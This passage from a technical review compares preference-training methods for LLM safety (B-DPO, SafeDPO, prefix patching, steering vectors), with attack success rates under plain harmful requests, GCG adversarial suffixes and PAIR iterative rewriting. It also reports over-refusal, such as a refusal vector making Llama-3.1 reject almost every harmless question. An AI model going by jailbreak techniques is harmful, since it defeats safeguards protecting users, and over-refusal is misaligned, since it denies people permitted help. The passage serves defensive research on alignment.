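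In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the developers of W-DOOR) propose that DPO makes a model learn too much from whichever response in a pair it already understands better. They measure understanding by mutual information I, the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with the prompt.

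Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by λ⁺ and the rejected response's by λ⁻:

λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^α / ( (I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α ), λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^α / ( (I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α )

In this formula, α is a tuning constant set to 1.5. If the preferred response has I⁺ = 2 and the rejected one has I⁻ = 1, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO. All tokens within a response still share one weight, so this is a sequence-level change.

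Three models were trained on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The attack success rates below are 100% minus the reported safety scores. StrongREJECT consists of plain harmful requests, GCG adds adversarial suffixes, and PAIR uses a second model to keep rewriting the request.

| Model and test | Original model | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, StrongREJECT | 19.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
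| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 2.6% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 42% | 24% | 32% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B, StrongREJECT | 52.9% | 29.7% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 23.0% | 34.8% | 53.3% | 18.2% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 68% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B, StrongREJECT | 32.5% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 14.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 24.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 56% | 44% | 48% | 42% |

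B-DPO has the lowest rate in every row, and its school mathematics scores stayed within about a point of DPO's. Its lead on PAIR is small, since each prompt there accounts for two points. DPO made Mistral more vulnerable to suffixes, but B-DPO did not.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. On Qwen2, the balanced weights alone lowered attack success on StrongREJECT by 1.3 points compared with DPO, and the extra factor alone lowered it by 2.6. Together they lowered it by 8.0. Zhao and colleagues say that unequal weights can make training oscillate or overfit unless something controls the overall size of the update. This would explain why the weights need the factor, but not why the factor helps on its own.

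Zhao and colleagues also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't include an over-refusal rate. On harmful prompts, the models usually had higher mutual information with the safe response. In those cases, B-DPO puts less weight on making refusals more likely and more on making harmful answers less likely. This might reduce over-refusal, but it might also increase displacement, since the rejected response is pushed down harder. The published scores don't measure either effect.

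### Sensitivity to β and supervised training first

A smaller β makes DPO keep widening the margin M between the two responses for longer. The weight on a pair halves when βM reaches 1.1, so the margin must reach 11 at β = 0.1 but 110 at β = 0.01. A margin of 110 means that the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. The gradient is also multiplied by β, so a smaller β shrinks it, but the optimisers that most developers use rescale gradients and largely cancel this effect.

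When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01 on Llama-3.1, DPO's response quality collapsed. Its attack success rate was then meaningless because the model could no longer write useful answers, including harmful ones. Raising β didn't reliably keep DPO or SafeDPO closer to the reference policy, whereas raising Suan's β did. In Tran and colleagues' safety stage, a very weak penalty combined with long training also sometimes corrupted the text.

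Supervised training before DPO can prevent some of this damage. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) froze the model and trained 50 artificial token vectors that they place in front of every prompt. DPO damaged the text much less when they first trained the vectors to imitate a safer model. The damage was a jump in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model.

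After imitation, the patched model ranked the safer response above the toxic one about half the time, no better than chance. That share rose once DPO began. Imitation had therefore taught the model to write fluent responses like the safer model's, but not to reject toxic ones.

The two stages together cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic response in 25 attempts from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9. On Llama-3-8B it rose from 8.0 to 14.4, compared with 9.5 for the safer model, so the two stages limited the damage but didn't remove it. Arif and colleagues also discarded pairs with similar toxicity scores, which should reduce the kind of ambiguity that Razin and colleagues found harmful.

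Starting from a supervised model doesn't fully prevent displacement. In Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers even though the models had already had supervised training on them. A supervised term in the preference loss, by contrast, keeps training the model on the preferred response throughout preference training.

### Whether changing the level would help

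Likelihood displacement comes from comparing two responses only by how much more likely one is than the other. The one-word experiments show that working at the sequence level rather than the token level isn't the cause, because a one-token response has the same probability at both levels. TBPO also rewards a difference, but at each token position. Its correction for differing contexts wasn't designed to keep both tokens likely, so displacement could probably occur with TBPO too.

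An effective remedy therefore has to add something to the loss besides the difference between the two responses. A supervised term does this token by token, and Suan's second term does it for whole responses. Filtering doesn't change the loss but removes the pairs on which it is most likely to go wrong. B-DPO weights the two responses unequally, so its loss no longer depends only on the difference between them, but it doesn't stop the preferred response from losing probability.

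Training on stored data makes displacement harder to notice. In the three-response example, the probability of compliance rises to 65% even though no pair contains a compliant response. As with the unjudged response in Xu and colleagues' example, a judge could catch this only if the model generated new responses during training. Razin and colleagues used pairs generated by the models they trained, but only before training began. Generating new responses wouldn't change the loss, and the GRPO results show that correct answers can still gain very little probability. It also wouldn't reduce over-refusal unless the prompts included harmless requests and the judge penalised refusing them.

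Weighting all tokens equally plays a smaller part. When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO pushes down words such as "can't" in the rejected one as hard as any others. TIS-DPO's weights could reduce that push to about a fifth for words typical of good responses, which might protect refusals in general, though this is inferred from the formula, not measured. The same weights could worsen over-refusal, because they favour the words that Tran and colleagues found rising on random prompts. W-DOOR's small increase in refusals of harmless requests fits this concern. TSDI works on single tokens but corrects the model after training, so its success doesn't show that token-level training would have avoided the problem.

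### Whether a steering vector is less exposed

Direct measurements of likelihood displacement in trained steering vectors are hard to find, so most of what follows is inference. Freezing the weights doesn't remove the cause, because the two-dimensional example already keeps every weight fixed and only moves an activation, as a steering vector does. A vector trained on many pairs that favour polite refusals over blunt ones could learn the direction (−1, 1) and make the model comply more often. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Arif and colleagues, who trained a prefix of about 200,000 parameters on a frozen model and found that DPO alone still damaged the text.

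A steering vector has the advantage that it can't adjust separately to each preference pair. Directions specific to single pairs tend to cancel, while a direction common to most pairs remains. If the pairs contrast refusals with harmful answers, the common direction should mostly represent refusal. If most pairs contain two refusals, it could represent style instead, with an unpredictable effect on compliance.

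Over-refusal is probably a greater risk for a constant vector than for trained weights. A vector added near the output raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens on every prompt, much like the shift that Tran and colleagues measured. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can respond differently to harmful and harmless text, but Sheng and colleagues' plain refusal vector still made Llama-3.1 reject almost every harmless question. However, the vector's strength is easy to reduce after training, unlike a change spread across the weights.

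Razin and colleagues' preference pairs would make a good test. A developer could train one steering vector on the full set and another on the filtered 5%, then measure the probability of the preferred refusals and the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts at several steering strengths.
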